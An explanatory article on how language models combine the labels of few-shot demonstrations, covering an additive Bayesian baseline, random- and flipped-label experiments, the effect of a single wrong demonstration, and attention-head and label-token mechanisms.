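# How language models combine the labels of in-context examples, and why some examples count more

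## Few-shot prompts and what it would mean to weigh examples equally

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. It became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, a model from OpenAI. A few-shot prompt consists of demonstrations, each an input with its label, followed by the query, a new input whose label the model has to supply. A short one looks like this:

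```
The room smelled of smoke -> bar
Our guide was patient and funny -> foo
They charged me twice for one ticket -> bar
The best bread I have eaten in years -> foo
Nobody answered the phone all week ->
```

The right continuation is "bar". Ordinary English does not link that word to complaints, so the model has to get the link from the four demonstrations. They show that each line ends in one of two words, that the choice depends on whether the sentence is a complaint or praise (and not on its length or whether it mentions food), and that "bar" follows complaints. The model also has to recognise the last sentence as a complaint, which it can do using what it learned in training. The preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts of this form in open models of three to four billion parameters, and reports that the models gave the right label 96% of the time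 with six demonstrations per label.

That success leaves open how several labels turn into one answer, and whether each demonstration has the same say in it.

### Tokens, margins and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities sum to one. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities.

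With two possible labels, the useful measure is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the alternative. For one-token labels, the softmax's normalizing term cancels, so the margin is the difference between the two logits. It is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 2.7. A margin of zero means that the model rates both labels as equally likely. The margin registers changes that accuracy misses, because accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that the Falcon models' probabilities kept improving as the prompt grew, long after accuracy had levelled off.

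A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests. Both can label a query from demonstrations, but most research on how they do this internally uses base models.

The model holds one vector for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that Gao and Gao studied. Each layer adds to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The model computes the logits for the answer from the final state of the residual stream at the last position, which here is the arrow after the query.

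Information moves between positions only through attention heads, and each layer has several of them. A head computes a query vector *q* at the position that receives information, and a key vector *k* and a value vector *v* at every position it can draw on. (The query vector belongs to the head and has nothing to do with the query sentence, beyond the shared name.) The match between *q* and each *k* decides how much of each *v* the head passes along:

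$$a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and *a<sub>j</sub>* is the attention weight on position *j*. This is the same softmax as before, now applied over positions. Three positions with match scores of 2, 0 and 0 receive attention weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights always sum to one, so a head computes a weighted average, and more weight on one demonstration means less weight on other positions.

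A causal mask lets an attention head at each position use information only from that position and earlier ones. The prediction of the fifth label can therefore depend on the four demonstrations before it but not on any after it. Kossen and colleagues use this to measure, in a single pass through a long prompt, how well the model does with no examples, with one, with two and so on. The mask also means that the vectors for the fourth demonstration can contain information from the first three, while those for the first contain nothing from the others. Shuffling the demonstrations therefore changes the computation, and nothing in the architecture guarantees the same result.

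### Three meanings of "equal"

The claim that a model weighs its examples equally can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The weakest sense of weighing examples equally is *order invariance*, which means that the same demonstrations give the same prediction in any order. Kossen and colleagues relied on this sense when they set out to refute the hypothesis that a model considers all the information in its context equally. They compared language models with an idealised "conventional learner", which uses the labels, can learn any label relationship given enough data, and considers all the data equally. Their test changes the labelling rule within the prompt. One version has *N* demonstrations with the usual labels and then *N* with the labels flipped, another puts the flipped ones first, and a third alternates between the two. After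 2*N* demonstrations, each prompt contains *N* examples of each rule, so an order-invariant learner should give the same predictions for all three, but the models they tested did not.

*Equal evidence* is the stronger condition that every demonstration shifts the log-odds of the answer by the same amount. It implies order invariance, because a sum of equal shifts is the same in any order. But a learner can be order-invariant without satisfying equal evidence, for example if it uses only the demonstration most similar to the query.

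*Equal evidence after relevance* lies between them. Under this definition, a demonstration's weight may depend only on how relevant it is to the query, not on its position in the prompt.

A good learner should not, in general, weigh all examples equally. If the query is about an unanswered phone, a complaint about customer service is more informative than a complaint about soup, at least when the boundary between the labels is uncertain. An example that repeats an earlier one word for word adds little or nothing. The order of the examples, however, should not matter if they are independent draws from one source with one rule. Their order then contains no information about the rule, so a learner whose answer changes with it is responding to noise.

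The changing-rule test doesn't meet that condition, which weakens it slightly. A prompt that switches rules halfway is not a set of independent draws from one source, and a sensible reader might conclude that the convention had changed and follow the newer one. The result of Kossen and colleagues shows that the models used early and late demonstrations differently, but it cannot by itself show that they were wrong to do so. Shuffling demonstrations that all follow one rule is a cleaner test for error.

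### The additive baseline

Equal evidence has an exact form, which serves as a yardstick for everything a model actually does. Suppose there are only two candidate rules, "complaint gives bar, compliment gives foo" and the reverse, and that the query is plainly a complaint. Then

$$\text{log-odds of bar}=\text{prior}+\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad \text{all } w_i=1$$

The prior is the log-odds before any demonstration, which for a language model is its pre-training preference. The evidence *e<sub>i</sub>* is the logarithm of how many times more probable demonstration *i* is under the first rule than under the second. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of that evidence the learner uses. When every weight is one, the formula is Bayes' rule for independent evidence, written in logarithms so that products become sums.

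Suppose a prompt has eight demonstrations, and each label is right with probability 0.8. A complaint labelled "bar" then has probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second, so it adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 nats to the log odds of the first rule. A compliment labelled "foo" adds the same amount, and a demonstration that fits the second rule subtracts it. If six demonstrations support the first rule, two support the second, and the prior log odds are zero, the total is 4 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 5.55 nats, or odds of 256 to 1. The total is the same wherever the two opposing demonstrations appear in the prompt.

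If the last two places count double, putting the dissenters there lowers the total to 2.77 nats, or odds of 16 to 1. Putting two supporters there instead raises it to 8.32 nats, or about 4,000 to 1, with the same eight demonstrations.

The size of a margin alone is not enough to tell whether the weights are equal. Twelve agreeing demonstrations at 1.39 nats each would add up to 16.6 nats, but on prompts with twelve consistent demonstrations and arbitrary labels, Gao and Gao measured an average margin of 1.62 nats in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. The twelve weights might still be identical but small, or each demonstration might carry less evidence than a reliability of 0.8 implies. The output can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the product of *w* and *e*. The margin also has a ceiling if the learner predicts the next label as it will appear, errors included.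 If such a learner takes labels to be right 80% of the time, its margin can never exceed 1.39 nats, however certain it is of the rule. Equality therefore depends on the ratios between weights, that is, on whether one demonstration moves the margin further than another that carries the same evidence. A model can discount all its evidence alike and still weigh its examples equally.

*Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (Chang and Jia, 2022) comes closest to fitting this baseline to real models. Chang and Jia used two open models, GPT-J-6B (2021) and OPT-13B (2022), on five classification tasks with three or four demonstrations per prompt. For each test query, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the model's margin as a constant plus a weight for each demonstration in the prompt, where the weight depends on both the demonstration and its position. They tested the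 regressions on 5,000 prompts with unseen combinations of demonstrations. The correlation between predicted and actual margins ranged from 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the task and model.

This is good evidence that contributions roughly add, but no evidence that they are equal, because the regression allows every demonstration its own weight at every position, and a new set of weights for every query. Chang and Jia also fine-tuned a separate regression for each pattern of labels (sixteen for a two-label task with four demonstrations) because the pattern had such a large effect on the predictions. These separate regressions absorb any interaction between the labels in a prompt, so the fit supports addition only within a fixed pattern of labels, in short prompts.

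### Measuring the weight of one demonstration

The most direct way to measure a demonstration's weight is to remove it and see how much the margin changes. In the worked example, removing one supporting demonstration lowers the total from 5.55 to 4.16 nats. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the simplest version of this test, comparing how difficult a response is for the model with one demonstration in the prompt and with none.

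The trouble is that a demonstration's effect depends on its company. Chang and Jia scored examples by how well the model did with each of them alone in the prompt, and found that those scores were a poor guide to prompts of three or four. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), a preprint, likewise treats the usefulness of an example as dependent on the other examples and on the queries. So a weight usually means an average over many prompts. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, drew random sets of demonstrations, measured the accuracy each set produced, and defined the influence of an example as

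$$I(x)=\text{mean accuracy of prompts with } x-\text{mean accuracy of prompts without } x$$

Each example appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, prompts built from the most helpful fifth of the examples beat prompts built from the least helpful fifth by 16.3 percentage points in LLaMA-13B. That was the largest gap in the study. The method is noisy, and on a small pronoun-resolution task, three of the four models in the same comparison did worse with the supposedly helpful examples.

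*DemoShapley* (2024) scores each example by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what the example adds to the different sets it could join. In tests that started with ten demonstrations, removing those with the highest values hurt performance and removing those with the lowest improved it, though the relation was "not strictly linear". Chang and Jia prove that when the number of demonstrations is fixed, a Shapley value ranks examples in the same order as the mean accuracy of the prompts that contain them.

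Removing a demonstration also shortens the prompt, shifts earlier demonstrations closer to the query, and alters the balance of labels, any of which may move the margin. Flipping the label instead preserves the length and positions but still changes the label balance. In the additive baseline, a flip has twice the effect of a removal because a demonstration that counted for a label now counts against it, so the total drops from 5.55 to 2.77 nats. Gao and Gao avoided changing the label balance by keeping the label and swapping the sentence for one of the other class, using pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place. As a control, they replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. This moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, with an interval that included zero, so the effect of the real swap comes from the sentence's class and not its wording.

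Moving a demonstration without changing anything else in the set isolates the effect of its position. Nguyen and Wong ran all 24 orders of four demonstrations and computed each example's influence in each position. Averages can hide the effects of order. When Gao and Gao shuffled twelve demonstrations, the margin changed by more than a nat on half of the prompts, but the mean margin stayed the same because increases and decreases cancelled out.

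These methods all use only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas activation patching changes its internal activations. The researcher runs two matching prompts, copies an internal vector from one run into the same position in the other, and measures how much of the difference in margin this transfers. A knockout replaces an attention head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes the information the head contributed about the current prompt. Patching too much at once can mislead. Gao and Gao point out that if two prompts differ only in their labels, copying the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer must reproduce the whole difference, even in a transformer with random weights. Only narrower patches, to a few layers or to the values alone, reveal anything about what a model has learned.

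### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights alone don't measure a demonstration's influence, although they are easy to extract and already sum to one. A head passes along *a<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*, the product of the attention weight and the value, so a position with a large weight and a value close to zero contributes almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) suggests that this explains why separator tokens in BERT, an older language model, received very large attention weights even though changing those weights did not affect the predictions.

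*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which an attention weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the one contributed by a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. This is a realistic case, since positions with low attention in GPT-2 could have much longer value vectors. *Contribution Weights* (2026) adds direction as a third factor beside attention weight and length, because vectors that point the same way reinforce one another in the sum.

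A full account of one head's output doesn't explain the model's answer, because later layers may amplify or cancel that output. Some heads also work against the labels in the prompt. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads whose output makes the most recent label less likely as the answer.

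## Experiments that change the labels in the prompt

If every weight in the additive baseline were zero, a model would give the same answer whatever labels the prompt contained. The demonstrations could still help, because they show what the inputs look like and which words count as answers. In 2022 there was serious evidence that few-shot prompts work roughly this way.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, put sixteen demonstrations in each prompt and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's labels. They tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), with two methods of getting an answer from each, and counted these as twelve models. The direct method compares how probable each label is after the input, while the channel method compares how probable the input is after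 each label. Across 26 datasets, nearly all the models scored no more than five points lower with random labels than with correct ones. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

On nine of the datasets, Min and colleagues also made every label wrong. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model that Chang and Jia also used, lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. On multiple-choice questions it kept 97% of the improvement that demonstrations bring. Other changes did more damage. Replacing the input sentences with random text from another source cut scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four setups, and replacing the labels with random English words cut them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model the set of labels, the kind of text and the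 format, and that the pairing of inputs with labels contributes little.

Accuracy can stay flat even if the model uses every label, which weakens this argument. Suppose the pre-training preference already favours the correct answer by 2 nats, and sixteen demonstrations carry random labels for a two-label task. On average, the demonstrations for and against the correct rule cancel out. If each one counted in full, at 1.39 nats, chance imbalances would leave the model with the right answer on only about 60% of prompts. If each one counted a tenth as much, the demonstrations could overturn the preference only when all sixteen labels were wrong, which happens on one prompt in 65,536. A model that gives each label a small weight would therefore appear to ignore the labels.

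Sixteen wrong labels don't cancel out, however, so the all-wrong condition is the stronger evidence for Min and colleagues' view. In the same example, even weights of a tenth would add up to 2.2 nats against the correct answer, just enough to reverse the prediction. Where GPT-J kept nearly all its improvement under wrong labels, its weights must have been very small compared with its pre-training preference.

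Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that the averages hide large differences between tasks. They used 17 of the classification datasets with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line for accuracy against the percentage of correct labels:

$$\text{accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times(\text{percentage of labels that are correct})$$

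The slope *β*<sub>1</sub> is how many percentage points of accuracy the model gains for each additional percent of labels that are correct. In the paper's own setup, the average slope was 0.309, so changing the labels from all correct to all wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Slopes for individual tasks ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest on a set of hate-speech posts. On that set, GPT-J's accuracy was about 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

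The hate-speech figure is probably inflated. One label is much more common than the other in that dataset, so making the labels wrong also changes which one appears more often in the prompt. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in a few imbalanced datasets, performance and slopes fell, but the average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. In another test, they replaced the label words with letters, numbers or random words and kept the pairing between inputs and labels consistent. The models did better with these uninformative labels than with ordinary label words assigned at random, which they could only do by using the pairing.

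They also found that the size of the effect depends on seemingly minor experimental choices. The channel method and a more detailed task description in the prompt each lowered the slope, while more demonstrations raised it. An average over such choices can therefore show a small or large effect, depending on which ones are included.

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label test with Falcon and with Meta's LLaMa and LLaMa-2, on nine classification tasks. They measured accuracy and log-likelihood, the average log-probability of the correct label, for every number of demonstrations up to the limit of the context window. For LLaMa-2, the limit was 140 demonstrations on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The table shows how much random labels lowered both measures at the limit on three of the tasks. In each cell, the first number is the drop in log-likelihood,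 in nats, and the second is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | SST-2 (sentiment) | AG News (four topics) | RTE (does one text follow from another?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7B | 0.42 / 28.4 | 0.53 / 13.4 | 0.03 / 4.0 |
| LLaMa-2-13B | 0.41 / 19.8 | 0.81 / 34.6 | 0.06 / 1.6 |
| LLaMa-2-70B | 0.51 / 34.8 | 0.80 / 24.4 | 0.22 / 14.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.20 / 6.8 | 0.31 / 13.2 | −0.01 / −1.4 |
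| Falcon-40B | 0.34 / 20.2 | 0.90 / 49.4 | 0.01 / 0.4 |

A model that went from certainty to guessing evenly between two labels would lose 0.69 nats, and LLaMa-2-70B lost most of that, 0.51, on SST-2. With four labels, a model that went from certainty to even guessing would lose 1.39 nats, and LLaMa-2-70B lost 0.80 on AG News. LLaMa-2-70B did worse with random labels than with correct ones on all nine tasks. Most of the near-zero drops come from smaller models on tasks such as RTE, where they struggled to beat guessing even with correct labels.

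These losses are reasonable. If 140 labels have had nothing to do with their inputs, the next one probably won't either, so a good predictor should become unsure of it. Kossen and colleagues make the same point about the models' rising uncertainty.

They give four reasons why Min and colleagues found so little:

- Accuracy is a less sensitive measure than log-likelihood.
- The damage from random labels grows with the length of the prompt, and sixteen demonstrations are few.
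- Larger models react more, and only one of the earlier models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters.
- Some of the earlier results may have been close to guessing, which leaves random labels little to spoil.

The point about guessing has the best independent support. Min and colleagues themselves note that, with the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model did not do significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets. Yoo and colleagues found that the tasks with slopes below 0.1 were ones the models struggled with anyway.

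The choice of measure does not fully explain the difference, since a loss of 34.8 points is obvious in accuracy. The role of prompt length is harder to judge, because Min and colleagues varied it only in models with at most six billion parameters. With four or more demonstrations, the loss in those models mostly stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points. The large losses in the table may require both a long prompt and a capable model.

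Moderate label noise can affect a model's predictions without lowering its accuracy. When Kossen and colleagues randomised some of the SST-2 labels, the log-likelihood of LLaMa-2-70B fell once 20% were random, but its accuracy held up until the share reached about 60%. A random label on a balanced two-label task is right half the time, so roughly 30% of the labels were wrong at that point.

A later model shows the same dependence on labels. The 2025 preprint *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight classification tasks. Eight correctly labelled demonstrations raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%. Demonstrations with inverted labels lowered accuracy, and adding more of them lowered it further.

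### A task that no model had seen

The labels might still affect predictions only by helping the model recognise a task it learned in training. Correct sentiment labels, for example, might make it easier to identify the task as sentiment analysis, and random ones might make it harder, without the model learning any rule from the prompt. To rule this out, Kossen and colleagues needed a task whose answers could not have been in any training data.

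Two of the three researchers took the last 151 private messages they had sent each other on Slack, a workplace chat service, and removed 42 that were things like links or meeting notes. This left 58 messages from one researcher and 51 from the other. The model had to name the author of a new message. The messages had a median length of 68 characters, and some, such as the published sample "No problem!", contained very little evidence of who wrote them.

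Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, did better than guessing. LLaMa-2's accuracy and log-likelihood rose with more demonstrations, and larger versions did better. A model may well have learned in training what authorship identification is, but it had to learn from the labelled messages how these two people write to each other.

The labels were the authors' first names, which could leak the answer, because a message that greets one author by name was presumably written by the other. A model could exploit this without learning anything about style. However, Kossen and colleagues also ran the task with the names swapped and with arbitrary labels, and accuracy was very similar. A model that relied on the greetings alone would have done badly when the names were swapped. So the model does learn label relationships from the demonstrations, and the weights in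 the additive baseline can't all be zero.

### Reversing the rule part-way

Non-zero weights could still be equal. The changing-rule test from the previous section checks whether they are. Its three schedules give different results, and the direction of the differences matters as much as their existence.

If *N* = 20 and a learner counts each demonstration as 1.39 nats of evidence, twenty demonstrations with default labels add 27.7 nats in favour of the default rule, and twenty with flipped labels subtract the same amount. The total after forty demonstrations is zero whether the default labels come first, the flipped ones come first or the two alternate, so the learner returns to its pre-training preference. If the later half counted double, the total would instead be 27.7 nats in favour of whichever rule came second.

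The models' predictions began to change as soon as the labels did. After 2*N* demonstrations, they leaned towards the later rule, whether the labels had switched from default to flipped or from flipped to default. The lean towards flipped labels is more striking because it goes against the models' pre-training preference, which never fully disappeared even when every label in the prompt was flipped.

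Kossen and colleagues ran this test only with their larger models, and only on tasks where those models could learn flipped labels well. On tasks with more than two labels, "flipping" meant rotating them, so that in AG News a world story became "sports" and a sports story became "business". The schedules led to different predictions in almost every combination of model and task. LLaMa-2-70B on hate speech was a doubtful case because the schedules gave very similar results at first. The researchers then tried switching after 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations, and the difference was clearest after 30. This result deserves a little less confidence because it came from trying several settings, but the pattern across the other tasks doesn't depend on it.

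A preference for the later rule is easy to confuse with a preference for the last label word. Suppose that the early lines of a prompt follow "complaint gives bar", the later lines follow "complaint gives foo", and the last label before the query happens to be "foo". The two preferences then predict different things:

| Query | If the model favours the last label word | If the model favours the later rule |
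|---|---|---|
| A complaint | foo | foo |
| A compliment | foo | bar |

Only the compliment distinguishes a model that favours the last word from one that favours the later rule. The first would answer "foo" whatever the query is about, whereas the second would apply the newer convention to the query. In the experiments of Kossen and colleagues, the demonstrations came in random order, so the last label word varied. A bias towards that word would add noise to the predictions but wouldn't shift them consistently towards the later rule.

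The two preferences could even run in opposite directions in the same model. Gao and Gao found heads that work against the most recent label, removing a bias towards repeating it. These heads act on the label word, so a model that has them could still give more weight to recent demonstrations of a rule.

A change of rule can justify favouring later demonstrations, but in the letter-counting task of *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a preprint, every letter should count the same by definition. When the models answered without reasoning first, the latest letters still had the most influence. When they played several games in a row with feedback on the outcomes, the weight of the final letter grew, and the models became more confident while giving less probability to the correct answer. The letters are not labelled demonstrations, but the result suggests that the preference for recent evidence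 is not just a sensible response to a change of rule.

Earlier examples don't lose their influence at once when the task changes. *When Context Sticks*, a 2026 preprint, switches the task abruptly mid-prompt and measures both the error that the misleading earlier examples cause and the number of new examples a model needs to recover. The training curriculum affects how the two are related. The models are small transformers trained from scratch on numerical functions, so the results suggest possible mechanisms but don't show how large language models behave.

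### One wrong example among many

In a reversed prompt, half of the demonstrations support each rule. Real prompts are more likely to contain an occasional mistake than an even split. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, preprint, March 2026) tested what happens when exactly one demonstration is wrong.

Operator Induction and Fake Word Inference were designed to be tasks that models could not do from training alone and in which each demonstration carried the same evidence. In Operator Induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. From "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", it should infer addition and answer 9 for "6 ? 3". A wrong demonstration uses another operator, as in "7 ? 2 = 5". In Fake Word Inference, the model sees lines such as "zandolex vundelka means purple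 sheep" and has to work out which colour "zandolex" means. A wrong demonstration gives a different colour.

Jiao and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With no demonstrations, accuracy was 3% to 8% on the fake words and 32% to 42% on the operator task, where guessing among three operators would give about 33%. With four correct demonstrations, accuracy rose to between 82% and 99%.

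A single wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. The loss persisted with eight demonstrations, seven of them correct, and it depended on where the wrong one appeared in the prompt. Because the demonstrations in these tasks carry equivalent evidence, this dependence on position violates order invariance, and a change of rule can't justify it.

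On the operator task, among the answers that the wrong demonstration changed from correct to incorrect, 81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B followed that demonstration's operator. If the models had picked one of the two wrong operators at random, the share would have been about 50%.

Should an ideal learner also suffer from a wrong example? It should lose some confidence. Suppose the three operators are equally likely at the start, and that each demonstration shows the right operator with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. A demonstration then multiplies the odds of its own operator, against either of the others, by eight. The odds of the right operator against the one in the wrong demonstration are as follows:

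| Demonstrations | All correct | One wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8<sup>4</sup> = 4,096 to 1 | 8<sup>2</sup> = 64 to 1 |
| 8 | 8<sup>8</sup> ≈ 16.8 million to 1 | 8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 262,000 to 1 |

The correct operator remains by far the most probable one in every case. Jiao and colleagues measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so an ideal learner would become less sure but lose no accuracy. It also could not reasonably suspect a change of rule, because the model is told in the prompt that the question mark represents "the mathematical operator", in the singular.

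The result is also hard to fit into the additive baseline with unequal weights. If the model has no prior preference among the operators, one wrong demonstration can determine the answer against seven correct ones only if it outweighs all seven combined. Some positions may carry more weight than others, but a ratio that large seems implausible as a general rule. More likely, the models sometimes compute the answer in a way that isn't a weighted sum.

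One such route is reasoning in text. The prompts asked the models to think step by step, and the Qwen3 models ran in extended thinking mode, whereas the models in the random-label experiments gave their labels immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can test an operator against one line, find that it fits, and continue from there. A contradiction may well also lengthen the reasoning, and the limit was 2,048 tokens. If the text had no marked final answer, the scoring took the last number in it, so an unfinished chain of thought could count as a wrong answer. The 16-point loss may therefore come partly from reasoning errors and truncated answers, as well as from any misweighting of the demonstrations.

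On SST-2, LLaMa-2-70B kept its accuracy with about 30% wrong labels, but here a share of one in eight was enough to hurt performance. The most likely explanation is that a model has already learned which film reviews are positive, which keeps its answers stable when labels conflict, but hasn't learned what "?" or "zandolex" means. The two experiments also differ in the models, the number of demonstrations and the use of reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive. Jiao and colleagues tested nothing larger than eight billion parameters, and their figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for today's leading models.

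### What happens inside the model when examples conflict

Jiao and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the errors. They changed the prompt so the model had to name the operator instead of calculating a result and then examined the residual stream layer by layer.

Jiao and colleagues first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. Each probe was trained on one layer to detect whether any demonstration in the prompt used a particular operator. When one of four demonstrations was wrong, the probes detected both the right operator and the wrong one, most clearly from the early to the middle layers. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as the model encoding two competing rules at the same time, but the probes can't establish that. Their training data included prompts in which only one of the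 four demonstrations used the target operator, so they learned to detect an operator that appeared only once. An ideal learner would also store that information, because it has to register the exception before it can discount it.

The logit lens gives more direct evidence about the answer. This method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to see which words are already probable. Neither operator had any noticeable probability until the late layers. In the last layer shown, when all the demonstrations were right, the correct operator had an average probability of 0.532 and the wrong one had 0.000. With one wrong demonstration, the averages were 0.393 and 0.221.

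The correct operator is still ahead on average, but only by about 1.8 to 1. The demonstrations favour it by 3 to 1, and the ideal learner above would favour it by 64 to 1. Even a model that just matched the proportions in the prompt would do better. The logit lens results come from prompts that ask for the operator directly, which suggests chain-of-thought reasoning isn't the only cause of the problem.

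Based on this sequence, Jiao and colleagues propose that the failure has two phases, in which the model first takes in conflicting information in the early and middle layers and then fails to resolve the conflict in the late layers. They searched for attention heads that contribute to each phase.

What they call Vulnerability Heads pay a lot of attention to a particular demonstration and also change their output a great deal when that demonstration becomes wrong. The score for a head is the product of the two quantities:

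$$V_p=A_p\times\frac{\lVert o_{\text{wrong at }p}-o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

Here *A<sub>p</sub>* is the head's average attention to the tokens of the demonstration in position *p*, and *o* is the head's output vector at a token just before the answer. The fraction is the relative change in that output. Attention and sensitivity were only weakly correlated across heads, which also suggests that attention weights alone are a poor measure of influence. Heads with high scores were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

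Susceptible Heads, in the late layers, are defined as heads that contribute less to the correct operator relative to the wrong one when a wrong demonstration appears. But a head that adds up evidence correctly could also score high on this measure, because it should reduce its support for a rule when some of the evidence goes against it. In the ideal calculation with four demonstrations, one wrong example cuts the log odds in half, from 8.3 to 4.2 nats.

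Switching heads off is a better test of whether they cause errors. With one demonstration wrong, masking eight Vulnerability Heads improved accuracy by 11.1% in Llama-3.2-3B, and masking five Susceptible Heads improved it by 10.3% in Qwen3-0.6B. Masking random heads lowered accuracy, so the choice of heads matters. The improvements are relative, so a 10% gain from a baseline of 60% would bring accuracy to 66%. They are also the best results from a range of settings. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking five Vulnerability Heads instead of eight had no effect, and in Qwen3-4B, the model with the 81% share, no combination improved accuracy by more than 2%.

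The late heads, called Susceptible Heads, seem to be less specific to one task than the Vulnerability Heads. In Qwen3-4B, the operator and fake-word tasks shared ten of their top twenty Susceptible Heads but only four of their top twenty Vulnerability Heads. When Jiao and colleagues masked the ten Susceptible Heads that scored highest on the fake-word task, the models' accuracy on the operator task with a wrong demonstration still rose by an average of 3.8%. The two groups also appear to be connected, since masking Vulnerability Heads lowered the scores of the top Susceptible Heads more than masking random heads did.

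Masking Vulnerability Heads also made the position of the wrong demonstration matter less. The variance of the accuracy loss across positions fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the model and the number of heads, so most of the variance must come from other parts of the model.

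## How each example is stored at its label

A demonstration, whether its label is right or wrong, can affect the answer only through what the model has stored about it by the time it processes the query. To be useful, this stored information has to include both the class of the sentence and the label that follows it. The causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so in "They charged me twice for one ticket -> bar", the vectors for the sentence can't contain anything about "bar". The label token is the first position that can hold both facts, although later positions could hold them too.

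### Label words as anchors

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that the model collects the information it uses from each demonstration at that demonstration's label token. They studied GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and the larger GPT-J on four classification datasets, with one demonstration per class in each prompt.

They first computed saliency scores for GPT2-XL. The score for a connection between two positions is its attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the loss depends on the connection. Connections from the text to the label words scored high in the early layers, and connections from the label words to the final position scored highest in the deep layers.

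To test this causally, Wang and colleagues blocked the first of these flows. They set every attention weight from a label word to the words before it to zero, five layers at a time, so the label word could take in nothing from the demonstration in those layers. They measured how often the model still gave the same label, and how far its five most probable words overlapped with the original five. Blocking the first five layers changed the output greatly. Blocking the last five hardly changed it, and neither did isolating random non-label words. The results were similar when the label words had nothing to do with the task.

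The experiment shows that label tokens depend on information from earlier positions in the first few layers, but it can't identify that information. A label token cut off from all earlier words loses access to both the sentence and any sign that it is in an answer's position. Later work on other models places the transfer of the sentence's class in the middle layers, so the first five layers may supply something more basic.

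Wang and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with precomputed internal vectors from the label words. The model ran 1.8 times as fast and performed only slightly worse. This small loss in performance supports the idea that label tokens hold most of the information the model needs from the demonstrations.

### From the sentence to the label token

According to *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024), the model first encodes each example's sentence and then merges that encoding with the label. The experiments used Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six classification datasets, usually with four in-context examples.

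To find where the model encodes a sentence, one study compared its internal vectors with those of BGE M3, a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors. It checked whether sentences that are close neighbours in one model are also close in the other. The best match was at the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:". In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, this encoding formed within the first 28. A simple classifier that used the query's vectors at layer 34 found the right class 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the complete model. The class is available long before the model produces its answer, so the later layers don't make full use of it.

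In the second step, attention heads copy the encoding from the colon to the label token. When Cho and colleagues replaced correct labels with wrong ones, almost the same number of heads attended strongly from the label token to the token before it. They also trained a classifier to detect the sentence's class at the colon and applied it to the label token. It could still detect the class there even when the label was wrong, although a right label made this easier and a wrong one harder.

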